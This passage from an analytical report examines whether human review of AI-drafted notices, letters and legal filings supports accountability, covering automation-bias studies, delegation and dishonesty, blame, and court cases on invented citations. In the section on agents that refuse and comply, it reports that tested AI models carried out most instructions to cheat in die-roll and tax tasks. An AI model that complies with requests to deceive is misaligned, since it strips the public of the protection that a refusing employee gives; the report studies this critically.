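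The instructions for reaching a human may help patients more than the disclaimer does, because a patient who doubts the dose in a letter can telephone and ask. The clinic can leave these instructions out if a doctor has reviewed the letter, presumably because the patient can ask the doctor. That is reasonable if the letter names the doctor, but the exemption does not require it to. A doctor the patient has never met could approve the letter, and the clinic could then send it in its own name with no telephone number.

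### Whether the exemptions reward real review

Both laws give organisations a way to avoid a label they may not want, and there is a good argument for this. If a competent person has checked a text and someone will answer for it, readers have less need to know what software produced the first draft. Readers would also soon learn very little from a label if it appeared on every text in which AI played a part. The exemption gives publishers a reason to pay for checking, which a duty to label everything would not.

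But neither law requires a check. A company willing to use the label can publish contamination notices that nobody has read. The exemption encourages review only if the company expects the label to hurt it, for example by reducing customers' trust. Suppose a specialist's check costs €300 and a quick glance costs €5. The company can lawfully pay €300 and leave out the label, or pay nothing and include it. The cheapest way to avoid the label is to pay €5 and claim to have reviewed the notice, which becomes more tempting the more the company dislikes the label.

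Fines are meant to deter companies from skimming a notice instead of checking it. They can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of Article 50, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). But a large fine deters little if the company is unlikely to get caught, and an authority can't tell from the notice itself whether the reviewer checked it or only skimmed it. A report of an obvious mistake might raise suspicion, but it wouldn't prove that the review was careless, because careful reviewers also make mistakes.

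The first draft of the Code, the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), asked organisations to record the date of each review and the version that the reviewer approved. The final Code dropped both. These records would have shown whether the AI changed the text after approval, though they would not have proved that the reviewer had read it carefully. If a company had only one reviewer, the dates could also have shown that this person approved 300 notices in one day.

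The Code still requires an overview of staff, which may expose the worst cases. If a company publishes 400 AI-written notices a month and its only reviewer spends 20 hours a month on them, each notice gets three minutes on average. An authority could reasonably ask how anyone checks safety advice in that time. The overview would be less useful against a company that has plenty of reviewers on paper but expects them to approve whatever they receive.

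Requiring records could let officials look into how newspapers edit their stories. The Code includes a promise to protect editorial independence and journalists' sources, and a log of who changed what in an article about a minister could endanger both. But media companies already have their own route to the exemption, so this concern does not justify sparing a water company, or a listed company that publishes AI-written reports for investors, from keeping records. For them, the Code could require a short note of who checked the text, when, and against which source. The water company's reviewer would have had no source to enter, and that might have stopped the notice.

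## Whether human reviewers catch the AI's errors

Both exemptions assume that a competent person reading an AI's draft will notice its errors. In 2025 a team led by Biro tested this on 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area and published the results in npj Digital Medicine. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, each physician reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to common patient messages, four of which contained a serious error. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another contained outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth discussed stomach viruses, although the child in that case had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

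At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one caught all four. Between seven and nine sent each faulty draft exactly as the AI had written it, so at least four must have edited each draft without fixing the error. An edited draft is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the facts, which supports the European Commission's view that correcting the grammar is not a review.

Nineteen of the physicians called the AI's drafts helpful, 18 said they trusted its performance, and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use.

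Twenty physicians are a small sample, and they knew that no real patient would read their replies. Medical Economics mentions no comparison group that wrote replies unaided, so it is unclear how many of these dangers the physicians would have missed without the AI. A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did include a comparison, although it tested diagnosis, not letters. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. The newsletter writer Patel reports that the errors were in three of the six cases, and that average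 scores were 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second. Since only half the cases contained errors, scores on those cases presumably fell by more than the difference between the averages.

### Why people stop looking

Automation bias takes two forms. People overlook problems that the machine fails to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates both with examples from aviation and monitoring work. The physicians who sent the reply about stomach viruses arguably made both mistakes.

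Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting the AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and the most experienced radiologists' from 82% to 46%.

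The ten correct suggestions matter because people learn from them that checking finds nothing. Biro's team suggested that something similar had happened to the physicians, since most of their drafts were fine. But over a fifth of those drafts were faulty. If attention can slip within 18 messages when errors are that common, a reviewer who sees one bad draft a week will probably miss a larger share of them.

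Some of this inattention is reasonable. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to turn up an error. In this model, a sensible reviewer checks less as the AI improves and stops checking below a certain error rate. Until then, improving the AI makes the work faster but does not reduce the number of errors that get through, because the reduced checking offsets the improvement.

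Reviewers who trust the AI too much do worse than this. In Lijo's worked example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, and the reviewer believes the AI makes a tenth of its actual errors. Each task then seems to take 12 minutes less than it would with proper checking, but it takes more than 33 minutes longer once someone has dealt with the errors that got out. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. The experiment involved no people, so it is not direct evidence about human reviewers. But software does not tire, which suggests that underestimating the error rate can let errors through even without fatigue.

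Fluent writing probably makes errors harder to catch. People often take clumsy sentences as a sign of careless work, and a language model writes the wrong dose as smoothly as the right one. Lawyers have filed citations to cases an AI made up because the citations looked like any others. But the evidence on fluency is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect plausible and notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who edited scientific abstracts without knowing who wrote them changed the AI-written ones less, though these may have needed fewer changes. They also felt surer of their edits the more readable they found the text. Better support comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which people relied less on wrong answers if the accompanying explanation contradicted itself.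 Visible flaws made them suspicious, and polished text has fewer of those.

Reviewers also accept more errors when correcting them takes more effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check AI-suggested figures for carbon emissions against tables in company reports. Those who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions than the others did. Many email tools also make rejection more work than approval, because approving a draft takes one click and rejecting it means writing the email oneself. In the same study, a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference, but people who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors.

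### Warnings, highlighting and links

If inattention is the problem, the software could try to get reviewers to pay attention. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three ways of doing so with 400 American crowdworkers. They answered logic questions from a law-school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time, and could then change their answers. One group saw a reminder to verify the advice. Another saw the least certain words in the advice highlighted in red or pink. A third saw the reasoning without the answer and had to work out the answer themselves. The table covers cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

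| What participants saw | Followed wrong advice | Followed good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 66% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| Reasoning without the answer | 37% | 58% |

Highlighting and withholding the answer reduced trust in bad advice most. They also seem to have reduced trust in good advice, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the reminder clearly helped people tell good advice from bad, and it did not do so in a second task, in which people estimated how many objects were in a picture. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also warns that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears on every answer.

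These results suggest that a company would gain little by simply locking the "approve" button for a minute, since a delay gives reviewers time to check the advice but no information to check it against. Participants spent much longer on the advice when they had to work out the answer, and somewhat longer when it was highlighted, yet neither group judged the advice reliably better than those who saw the quick reminder.

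The reminder's success is also unusual. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of such studies, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as other students did. Telling people where an AI tends to fail worked better, and helped them spot errors in three kinds of task. For the water company, that would mean a note that the AI often gets filter advice wrong.

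Blanchard and colleagues say that links to sources also help because they make checking easier, whereas an explanation without sources can make people more inclined to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the evidence behind the links. An employer can make opening the links part of the job, but a website cannot require it of visitors.

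The most encouraging trial is reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how reliable its recommendation was likely to be. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored this half significantly higher on diagnostic reasoning.

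The traffic light showed physicians which cases deserved their attention, which a general warning cannot do. But its colour depended on the average rating from three other language models. If all the models make the same mistake about jug filters, the light will be green. Other models may also detect errors planted by researchers more easily than errors a model makes on its own.

### Four hundred drafts in a day

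Suppose a clerk at a water company has to approve 400 AI-drafted replies in an eight-hour day. With no breaks, that allows 72 seconds for each. Reading a 150-word draft takes about 40 seconds, and the clerk has to read the customer's letter as well. If 2% of the drafts are faulty, the clerk sees eight faulty ones a day, about one an hour. A clerk who catches half of them lets four through each day, or around 900 in a working year.

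Catching half may be optimistic, since no more than seven of the 20 physicians in Biro's simulation caught any one error. At that rate, at least five of the eight bad drafts would reach customers. A better AI would not necessarily help. If the provider halved the error rate and the clerk stopped checking because bad drafts now came only every two hours, four would still reach customers.

Lijo's model gives a rough idea of how long a proper check would take. If the clerk finds half the errors in the first 72 seconds, another 72 seconds should turn up half of those that remain, and so on. Catching 90% would take about four minutes per draft. The clerk could then approve 120 drafts a day, and the company would need three or four clerks instead of one. By the same model, 72 seconds is enough only if a missed error takes up no more than about three extra hours of somebody's time. That may be true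 of a wrong meter-reading date, but not of advice that makes a baby ill.

Clinicians' experience suggests that four minutes is a reasonable time to spend on a reply. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the drafts save about 20 seconds per reply, which implies that a reply still takes over four minutes with AI. Even that saving may disappear. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they got, and the system gave them more to review by also drafting replies to the many messages that needed none. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors and found that AI drafts often missed the clinical context and could add to the editing. One of the researchers, Sarah Preum, told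 Patient Care Online that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one" (*AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing*, 2026).

A manager who bought the AI to save time will be tempted to cut the time spent checking its output, and the clerk's log will list 400 approvals no matter how carefully the clerk checked.

### Whether a human check protects the public or the system

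*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues from evidence of this kind that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. Ben Green argues that the policies also cause harm, because the promise of a human check seems to answer any objection to a faulty algorithm and so makes it easier for an agency to adopt one. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the frontline employee who approved the result, and who becomes a moral crumple zone. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

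The clerk's job closely fits this description. The company would find it harder to defend sending 400 letters a day that no employee had read, even though customers might be only slightly worse off.

Defenders of human review reply that much of the evidence comes from people who had no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their work, and three others with such experts found only weak signs of it. Green himself acknowledges that oversight worked fairly well in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode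 many of their software's mistaken risk scores.

Expertise alone is not enough, because Biro's physicians and the 27 radiologists were experts doing familiar work and still missed most of the errors. It may matter as much whether the subject allows reviewers to check what the AI says. A clerk can look up whether filtered water needs boiling, but there is no way to check in advance whether a defendant will reoffend. Green's argument is about government decisions, many of which rest on predictions, so it applies less strongly to factual messages if the reviewer has the facts available.

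The two sides are closer on what to do next. Green wants agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. A company could produce such evidence by copying Biro's method. It could slip 50 drafts with known errors into the clerk's queue over a few months, stop any that the clerk approved from reaching customers, and publish the share the clerk caught. If the clerk caught 15, the company would know that its review was not a reason to trust the AI, and it could not fairly blame the clerk for the next mistake.

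### What would make an approval meaningful

Mao and colleagues argue that accountability must rest with at least one person who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome. To meet that standard, someone who approves messages needs time, knowledge and authority.

The time a reviewer spends on a draft should depend on how much harm an error in it could do. Suppose 40 of the clerk's 400 drafts concern health. The clerk could spend eight minutes on each of those and 27 seconds on each of the others without working any longer. According to Lijo's model, the clerk would then catch about 99% of the errors in the health letters but under a quarter of the errors in the rest. Between five and six faulty letters would go out each day instead of four, but a letter with a health error would go out only about once every six months instead of twice a week. This works only if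 the company can reliably tell which letters concern health. If the AI sorts the letters, its sorting mistakes will be its most dangerous ones.

To check a draft, a reviewer first needs the customer's original message and the official advice open next to it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that juniors and non-specialists agree with its errors more often. So a health letter needs a reviewer who understands the official advice. It may also help if reviewers answer the main question before they see the draft. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* had its participants answer first because people who see the AI's advice along with the question have less reason to think for themselves. A clerk who has already written "boil it, filtered or not" is much more likely to stop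 at a sentence in the draft that contradicts it.

Reviewers need more than a "reject" button to have authority over the AI's drafts. Beck and colleagues' result suggests that rejecting a draft should take no more effort than approving it. For example, the reviewer could pass a rejected draft to a colleague, who would write the reply. The reviewer also needs the power to override an output or stop the system, as the AI Act requires for overseers of high-risk AI. A clerk who must review 400 drafts by five o'clock can reject any one of them but can't spend four minutes on each, and only a manager can change that.

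## How using AI changes honesty and blame

A reviewer with enough time, knowledge and authority can still approve a message they know is false. Research on automation bias assumes that people want to catch the AI's errors, but handing a task to a machine may also change how honest people try to be and how much others blame them when a message causes harm.

Most people dislike thinking of themselves as liars, so lying makes them uncomfortable even if nobody finds out. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether delegating to a machine reduces that discomfort. They used a standard task in which participants see a die roll, report it, and earn one US cent for each point they report. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting a six every time earned 60.

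In the first study, some of the 597 American participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report them, and instructed it by writing a rule for each number on the die, choosing one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from, or setting a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
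| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote rules for the program | About 75% |
| Chose examples for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, used the same four groups, but people in the three delegation groups could report the rolls themselves instead. About half of them delegated, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

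Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicitly people had to request the cheating. Someone who writes rules has to specify the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a one. Someone who turns the dial towards profit only expresses a wish to earn more, and the program works out which rolls to misreport.

The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have looked dishonest six times out of seven. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

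Vagueness also can't explain why a quarter of the people who wrote rules cheated, a result Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Writing one dishonest rule may be easier than telling several lies in a row.

### Agents that refuse and agents that comply

People usually instruct today's AI in ordinary language, so in a third study 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human agent and an AI. By their own account, about a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that they asked for more from the AI than from the human. Outside raters thought 40% did, perhaps because some participants were reluctant to admit what they wanted or because their wording was ambiguous.

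Human and AI agents differed much more in how often they followed instructions to cheat than in what they were told to do. Köbis and colleagues paid 975 people to act as agents and follow instructions. Besides the die-roll task, they ran a tax task in which participants earned money and then declared their income, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The AI models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

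Those models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Developers have since replaced all of them, so these rates do not show what current AI would do. This does not limit the results for the dial and the rules in the same way, because they depend on how people behave when instructing a very simple program.

Köbis and colleagues also tested three kinds of message to discourage the AI from cheating. One said that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third prohibited misreporting. The prohibition worked best, but only when it came at the end of the user's own instruction. In the die-roll task, nothing else they tried stopped the three newer models from usually complying with requests to cheat. But such a prohibition only covers lies that its writer foresees. If the water company forbade its AI to call water safe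 without official advice, a manager could still have it understate how many homes were affected.

A manager who wants staff to send out a lie has to find an employee willing to write it. Many of the human agents refused, even though refusing cost them money. If an obedient AI replaces the employee, the public loses the protection of a possible refusal, even if the AI makes fewer honest mistakes.

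### From die rolls to messages

A false report of a die roll is a lie told for money, and Köbis and colleagues note that behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. But the participants stood to gain only 25 cents, and nobody relied on their reports. A company that lies about contaminated water may save far more, and its customers may fall ill. The larger gain might tempt people more, but the harm to customers might deter them. In the tax task, cheating hurt the Red Cross, and some people still asked for it.

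Ordinary instructions to an AI can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as the dial. A communications manager who types "tell customers that filtered water is safe" has written the lie herself. If she types "reassure customers and keep the number of calls down", she may get the same sentence and can later say she never asked for it. People give instructions like the second one every day with no dishonest purpose, so a dishonest person can give one without attracting much suspicion. Köbis and colleagues mention a real tool for writing customer reviews that got into legal trouble because it turned users' vague guidance into specific false claims.

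People can also delegate dishonesty through their choice of agent. In another experiment, participants saw how agents had reported past rolls and then picked one. They preferred dishonest agents, and chose completely dishonest machines more often than completely dishonest humans. Similarly, a charity could keep whichever AI raises the most money and never read what it tells donors.

Delegating to AI can make people more cooperative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. People were also using agents to avoid being generous before they could delegate to AI. In an older experiment the paper describes, participants let other humans decide how much to donate on their behalf, and tended to choose those who gave the least.

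### Signing words that feel like someone else's

Honest senders may also feel less connected to what an AI writes for them. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce four postcards each from New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI's draft for another, picked the third from three AI texts, and took the last exactly as the AI wrote it. They then posted each card on a website and filled in the author's name. Participants mostly felt that the three AI-written cards belonged to the AI, but for each of those three cards, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author, alone or with themselves.

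The form, which was just a blank field, may partly explain this silence. In a second study, 96 people chose authors from a menu that included the AI, and 71 of them credited it. Slightly more, 79, credited "Sasha", a fictional human ghostwriter.

Making small edits to a card did not clearly increase people's sense that it was theirs, though people who felt more in control of the content also felt more ownership. An employee who changes only a comma in an AI-written letter may therefore feel little more ownership of it than one who changes nothing.

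Draxler and colleagues studied postcards about an imaginary holiday, so their findings may not apply to texts such as safety notices. They also asked about ownership and authorship, not responsibility. A person can feel that a letter is not really theirs and still accept that they must answer for it. People might check a text less carefully if it doesn't feel like theirs, but these studies did not test that. One participant thought it was fine to leave out the AI's role "as long as the person using the AI reviews the text", which is close to the exemption in Article 50(4) of the AI Act.

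### Whether recipients blame the AI instead

An early experiment suggested that recipients may shift some blame from the sender to the AI. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had students chat with a stranger and try to agree on which of nine people should get the five places in a lifeboat. The stranger secretly worked for the researchers and either cooperated or refused to agree. Some students used WhatsApp, and others used Google's Allo, which suggested replies.

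After a failed conversation, students who had used WhatsApp gave their partner 83.5% of the responsibility on average, while those who had used Allo gave their partner 64%. The Allo users gave about 16% to the AI and the rest to themselves. When the conversation succeeded, they gave the AI almost none. Hohenstein and Jung concluded that the AI had acted as a moral crumple zone, although here the machine absorbed blame for a human.

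The evidence for this is weak. Each of the two groups whose conversations failed had only 24 students. Only the Allo users could assign a share to "AI", and people may feel they should fill in an extra box on a form. The partner also never used Allo's suggestions, so the AI wrote none of the messages that caused the trouble. The students could not have known this, but their answers show how easily people can blame an AI for what a person wrote.

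Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that the sender's blame should not shrink at all. People can deserve blame for a harm merely because they were reckless or negligent, which takes no effort, but to deserve credit for something good they have to put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice. Because AI saves effort, it reduces the credit people deserve without reducing the blame. A manager who publishes an excellent notice that an AI wrote in seconds deserves little praise for the writing. If she publishes a dangerous one without checking it, she deserves as much blame as if she had written it carelessly herself.

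Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) found in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* that public opinion broadly matches this argument about what people deserve. They asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore about Robin, who writes a blog post by hand, with an ordinary chatbot, or with one trained on Robin's earlier writing, then skims the post and publishes it. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. In Singapore, a programming error spoiled the comparison with handwritten posts.

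In the other three countries, using an ordinary chatbot lowered the credit Robin got for a useful post by 12 to 25 points on a 100-point scale. It did not significantly lower the blame for a harmful post in any country, and in Britain it raised the blame by 11 points. One American wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility".

Training the chatbot on Robin's own writing restored most of the credit but made no clear difference to blame, except possibly in China. Constantinescu would blame people for what their avatars say only if the avatars had been trained in this way. Robin was not using an avatar, but most people who judged the case evidently did not think blame depended on training.

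These results do not necessarily contradict the lifeboat experiment. Hohenstein and Jung's students had to divide 100% among everyone involved, whereas Earp and colleagues asked only about Robin. Someone could give Robin 90 points out of 100 and still think the AI was at fault too. Robin had also obviously been careless, so Earp and colleagues' results are a better guide to how people judge a sender who publishes an AI's text unread than to how they judge one who checked the text properly and missed something.

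### What an AI label does to an apology

Recipients also use messages to judge what the sender is like. Khadpe and colleagues tested this in two studies with 399 people, who imagined getting a message from a friend called John about a neighbourhood event. Some messages carried a label saying John had written parts of them with AI.

In the second study, participants rated John's warmth, a measure that included kindness and trustworthiness, on a seven-point scale. The label lowered his rating from 5.8 to 4.8 when he apologised and from 5.6 to 4.8 when he said thank you. When he bragged or blamed the participant for the event's failure, his ratings were slightly higher with the label, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

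Khadpe and colleagues conclude that an AI label makes a message weaker evidence of character, whether good or bad. The results for thanks and apologies support the claim about good character. When participants explained why John had used AI, about half the reasons they gave were that he needed help finding the words, and very few were that he didn't care. The claim that an AI label makes a harsh message seem less cold has much less support. The first study's results were in the same direction, but its result for blaming messages was not significant on its own either.

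If the theory is right, it may help explain why Hohenstein and Jung's students judged an uncooperative partner less harshly when an AI was involved. It would also give senders a reason to disclose AI use selectively. For example, a manager could hide the AI's role in writing an apology but mention it in a reprimand.

These effects may not extend to impersonal messages. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a review of 47 studies, found that attributing news to AI mostly either had no effect on its credibility or had effects that depended on the circumstances. Readers of a contamination notice want to know whether to boil their water, and may not care how warm the company seems. The company's apology to the parent who received the wrong advice is more like John's, so the effects may apply to it.

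### Whether the principle fails or needs enforcing

On one reading, this evidence counts against the human accountability principle. If responsibility comes from how people hold one another to account, and people assign some of it to the AI, then not all of it stays with humans. Senders who feel less responsible may also be right. Draxler and colleagues found that people who felt less control felt less ownership, and lack of control is a widely accepted excuse. An employee whose employer makes them send AI-written letters unchanged is right to feel less responsible for what the letters say.

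This is a good defence of that employee, but not of everyone who feels less responsible. The people who turned the dial towards profit chose the setting and kept the money. They avoided only having to spell out the lie. The students in the lifeboat experiment blamed an AI that had written none of their partner's messages. Feelings that change for such reasons are a poor guide to who is responsible.

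On the other reading, the principle needs enforcing because people do not reliably feel bound by it. A manager who gives a vague instruction, hoping for a convenient falsehood, is counting on being able to deny later that she asked for it. If she has to answer for whatever the AI writes, that denial protects her much less. A saved prompt may also be better evidence than a conversation in a corridor, and Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. This supports holding the company accountable in every case, and blaming managers who stayed vague to avoid knowing.

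None of these experiments tested whether people give more honest instructions when they expect consequences. Some indirect evidence comes from people who already have to answer for their work. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in Pakistan. Nine accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none let AI draft the learning objectives the plans had to meet. The teachers tended to delegate work they could check against a textbook or marking scheme. Eleven did not use AI to encourage or emotionally support students. Some government-school teachers marked quizzes themselves even when they had an answer key, because they expected students to look for signs of effort.

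These teachers described their own behaviour, and there was no comparison group of teachers who did not have to answer for their work. Still, they behaved as the second reading predicts, by keeping control of the decisions they would have to defend.

Enforcement could backfire if it made people hide their use of AI. They already have a reason to hide it, because they get less credit for good work done with AI and, at least in Britain, more blame for bad work. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want disclosure of AI use to be mandatory, partly because people who check a text need to know when to take extra care. Penalising senders more heavily just for using AI would therefore be a mistake. A court or employer should ask the same questions about a false notice whether a person or an AI drafted it, including what the sender knew and how carefully they checked.

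Better software could also reduce the need for enforcement. Köbis and colleagues recommend letting people do a task themselves, which 74% of participants in the last two studies said they would prefer in future. They also advise against designs that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine would do. A writing tool could list every factual claim it added to the manager's instruction and make her accept or delete each one. If she accepted "filtered water is safe", she could no longer say she had only asked the AI to reassure people.

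## How professions and public bodies assign accountability

Several professions decided who answers for a text long before software could write one. Lawyers sign each court filing, scientists put their names on their papers, and editors decide what a newspaper prints. Because a trainee, a research assistant or a news agency could have written the first draft, the rules rarely depended on who wrote it, and professional bodies have extended them to AI with few changes. The professions differ much more in whom the responsible person answers to and what happens to people who make mistakes.

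| Practice | Who answers | To whom | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The lawyer who signs or files, often with the firm | The court, the regulator, the client | Fines, costs, loss of the right to practise; prison for deliberate deception |
| Research | Every listed author | Journals, conferences, employers | Rejection, retraction, bans on submitting |
| Newspapers | The publisher and its editors | Readers, press councils, courts | Public reprimand, libel damages |
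| Public relations | Practitioners and the organisations they represent | Clients and professional associations | Nothing specific to AI in the main international codes |
| Police | The chief constable, officers and staff | Parliament, inspectors, the conduct watchdog | Public criticism, loss of office, disciplinary action |

### A signature that nobody can delegate

In American federal courts, a lawyer must sign every filing. By signing, the lawyer certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they have made reasonable inquiries and believe the filing has a proper basis in fact and law. The leading case on the signature's meaning is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). In a copyright suit, the lawyer Ray LeFlore had repeatedly claimed, without proper investigation, that the other side had forged his client's signature.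 The trial court imposed a $100,000 penalty, half on LeFlore and half on his firm.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided that the rule allowed judges to punish the signer but not the firm. Justice Scalia wrote that its purpose was to make signers aware of their "personal, nondelegable responsibility". Signers cannot rely on a trusted colleague to make sure that a filing is sound, because by signing they also tell the court that they have applied their own judgment. The Court later held that a client who signs a filing takes on the same duty.

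This reasoning applies unchanged to AI. A lawyer who signs an AI's draft without reading it has misinformed the court about what they did, even if every word of the draft is correct.

Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that one purpose of the signature was to give the court a person who could answer questions about a filing, perhaps years later, and that the court could still punish the firm as well. He thought lawyers might take more care if their mistakes could cost their colleagues money. Scalia answered that signers should understand that a filing is not a "team effort". The rule's drafters later sided with Marshall, and since 1993 Rule 11 has made firms share responsibility for their lawyers' violations except in unusual circumstances.

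Marshall's view also suits AI better. A signer can check one filing, but only the firm can decide which tools its staff use and how much time they get for checking.

The first famous AI case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), shows both kinds of responsibility. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research in an injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked for copies, they supplied some that ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed one $5,000 penalty, for which the lawyers and their firm were jointly liable, according to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. They also had to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. The judge punished them more for standing by the mistake after others had pointed it out than for making it.

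In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of the tools they use, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. Managers must set clear policies on AI and make sure staff follow them. The opinion is only advice, because state authorities and courts make and enforce the binding rules.

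### Five cases that did not exist

English judges have set out in the most detail what each person in a chain of lawyers is responsible for. The High Court of Justice's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough* (2025) dealt with two sets of false citations. In one, a homeless man had sued a London council for not giving him temporary accommodation. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that the law required the council to house him while it reviewed his case, although the statute says only that it may. A judge ordered her and the Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had instructed her, to pay the council £2,000 each.

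The barrister denied using AI, and the High Court could not establish where the cases had come from. The court still used the hearing to set out the duty of lawyers who use AI. They must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the official databases of judgments, before relying on it to advise a client or address a court. The same duty applies when they rely on research from a colleague who used AI, as it would with a trainee's work.

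The court then considered the people involved one at a time. When the council wrote that it could not find the cases, the barrister, a trainee, drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A paralegal at the law centre forwarded the draft to her supervisor, a solicitor, who told her to change "I" to "we" and send it. This made the trainee's excuse the law centre's official position without changing its substance.

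The court cleared the paralegal completely because she had asked for the missing cases several times and followed her supervisor's instructions. It referred the solicitor to his regulator, partly for failing to respond properly to a clear warning, and asked the regulator to examine how he had satisfied himself that the barrister was competent. The solicitor explained that the centre was an overstretched charity and had never routinely checked the citations barristers supplied. The judges accepted that it was overstretched but thought this made professional standards more important.

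The judges were more severe about the barrister. Either she had knowingly cited fake cases or she had used AI and then denied it in a sworn statement, and both would be contempt of court, which can lead to prison. But they decided not to start contempt proceedings, because she was very junior and apparently working beyond her competence, and because proceedings against her alone could not have examined the people who trained her and gave her the work. She said that nobody had checked any of her written work, though her chambers disputed that she had lacked supervision. The court asked the regulator to investigate both her conduct and her supervision. It said that in future cases it would expect to ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had met their own responsibilities.

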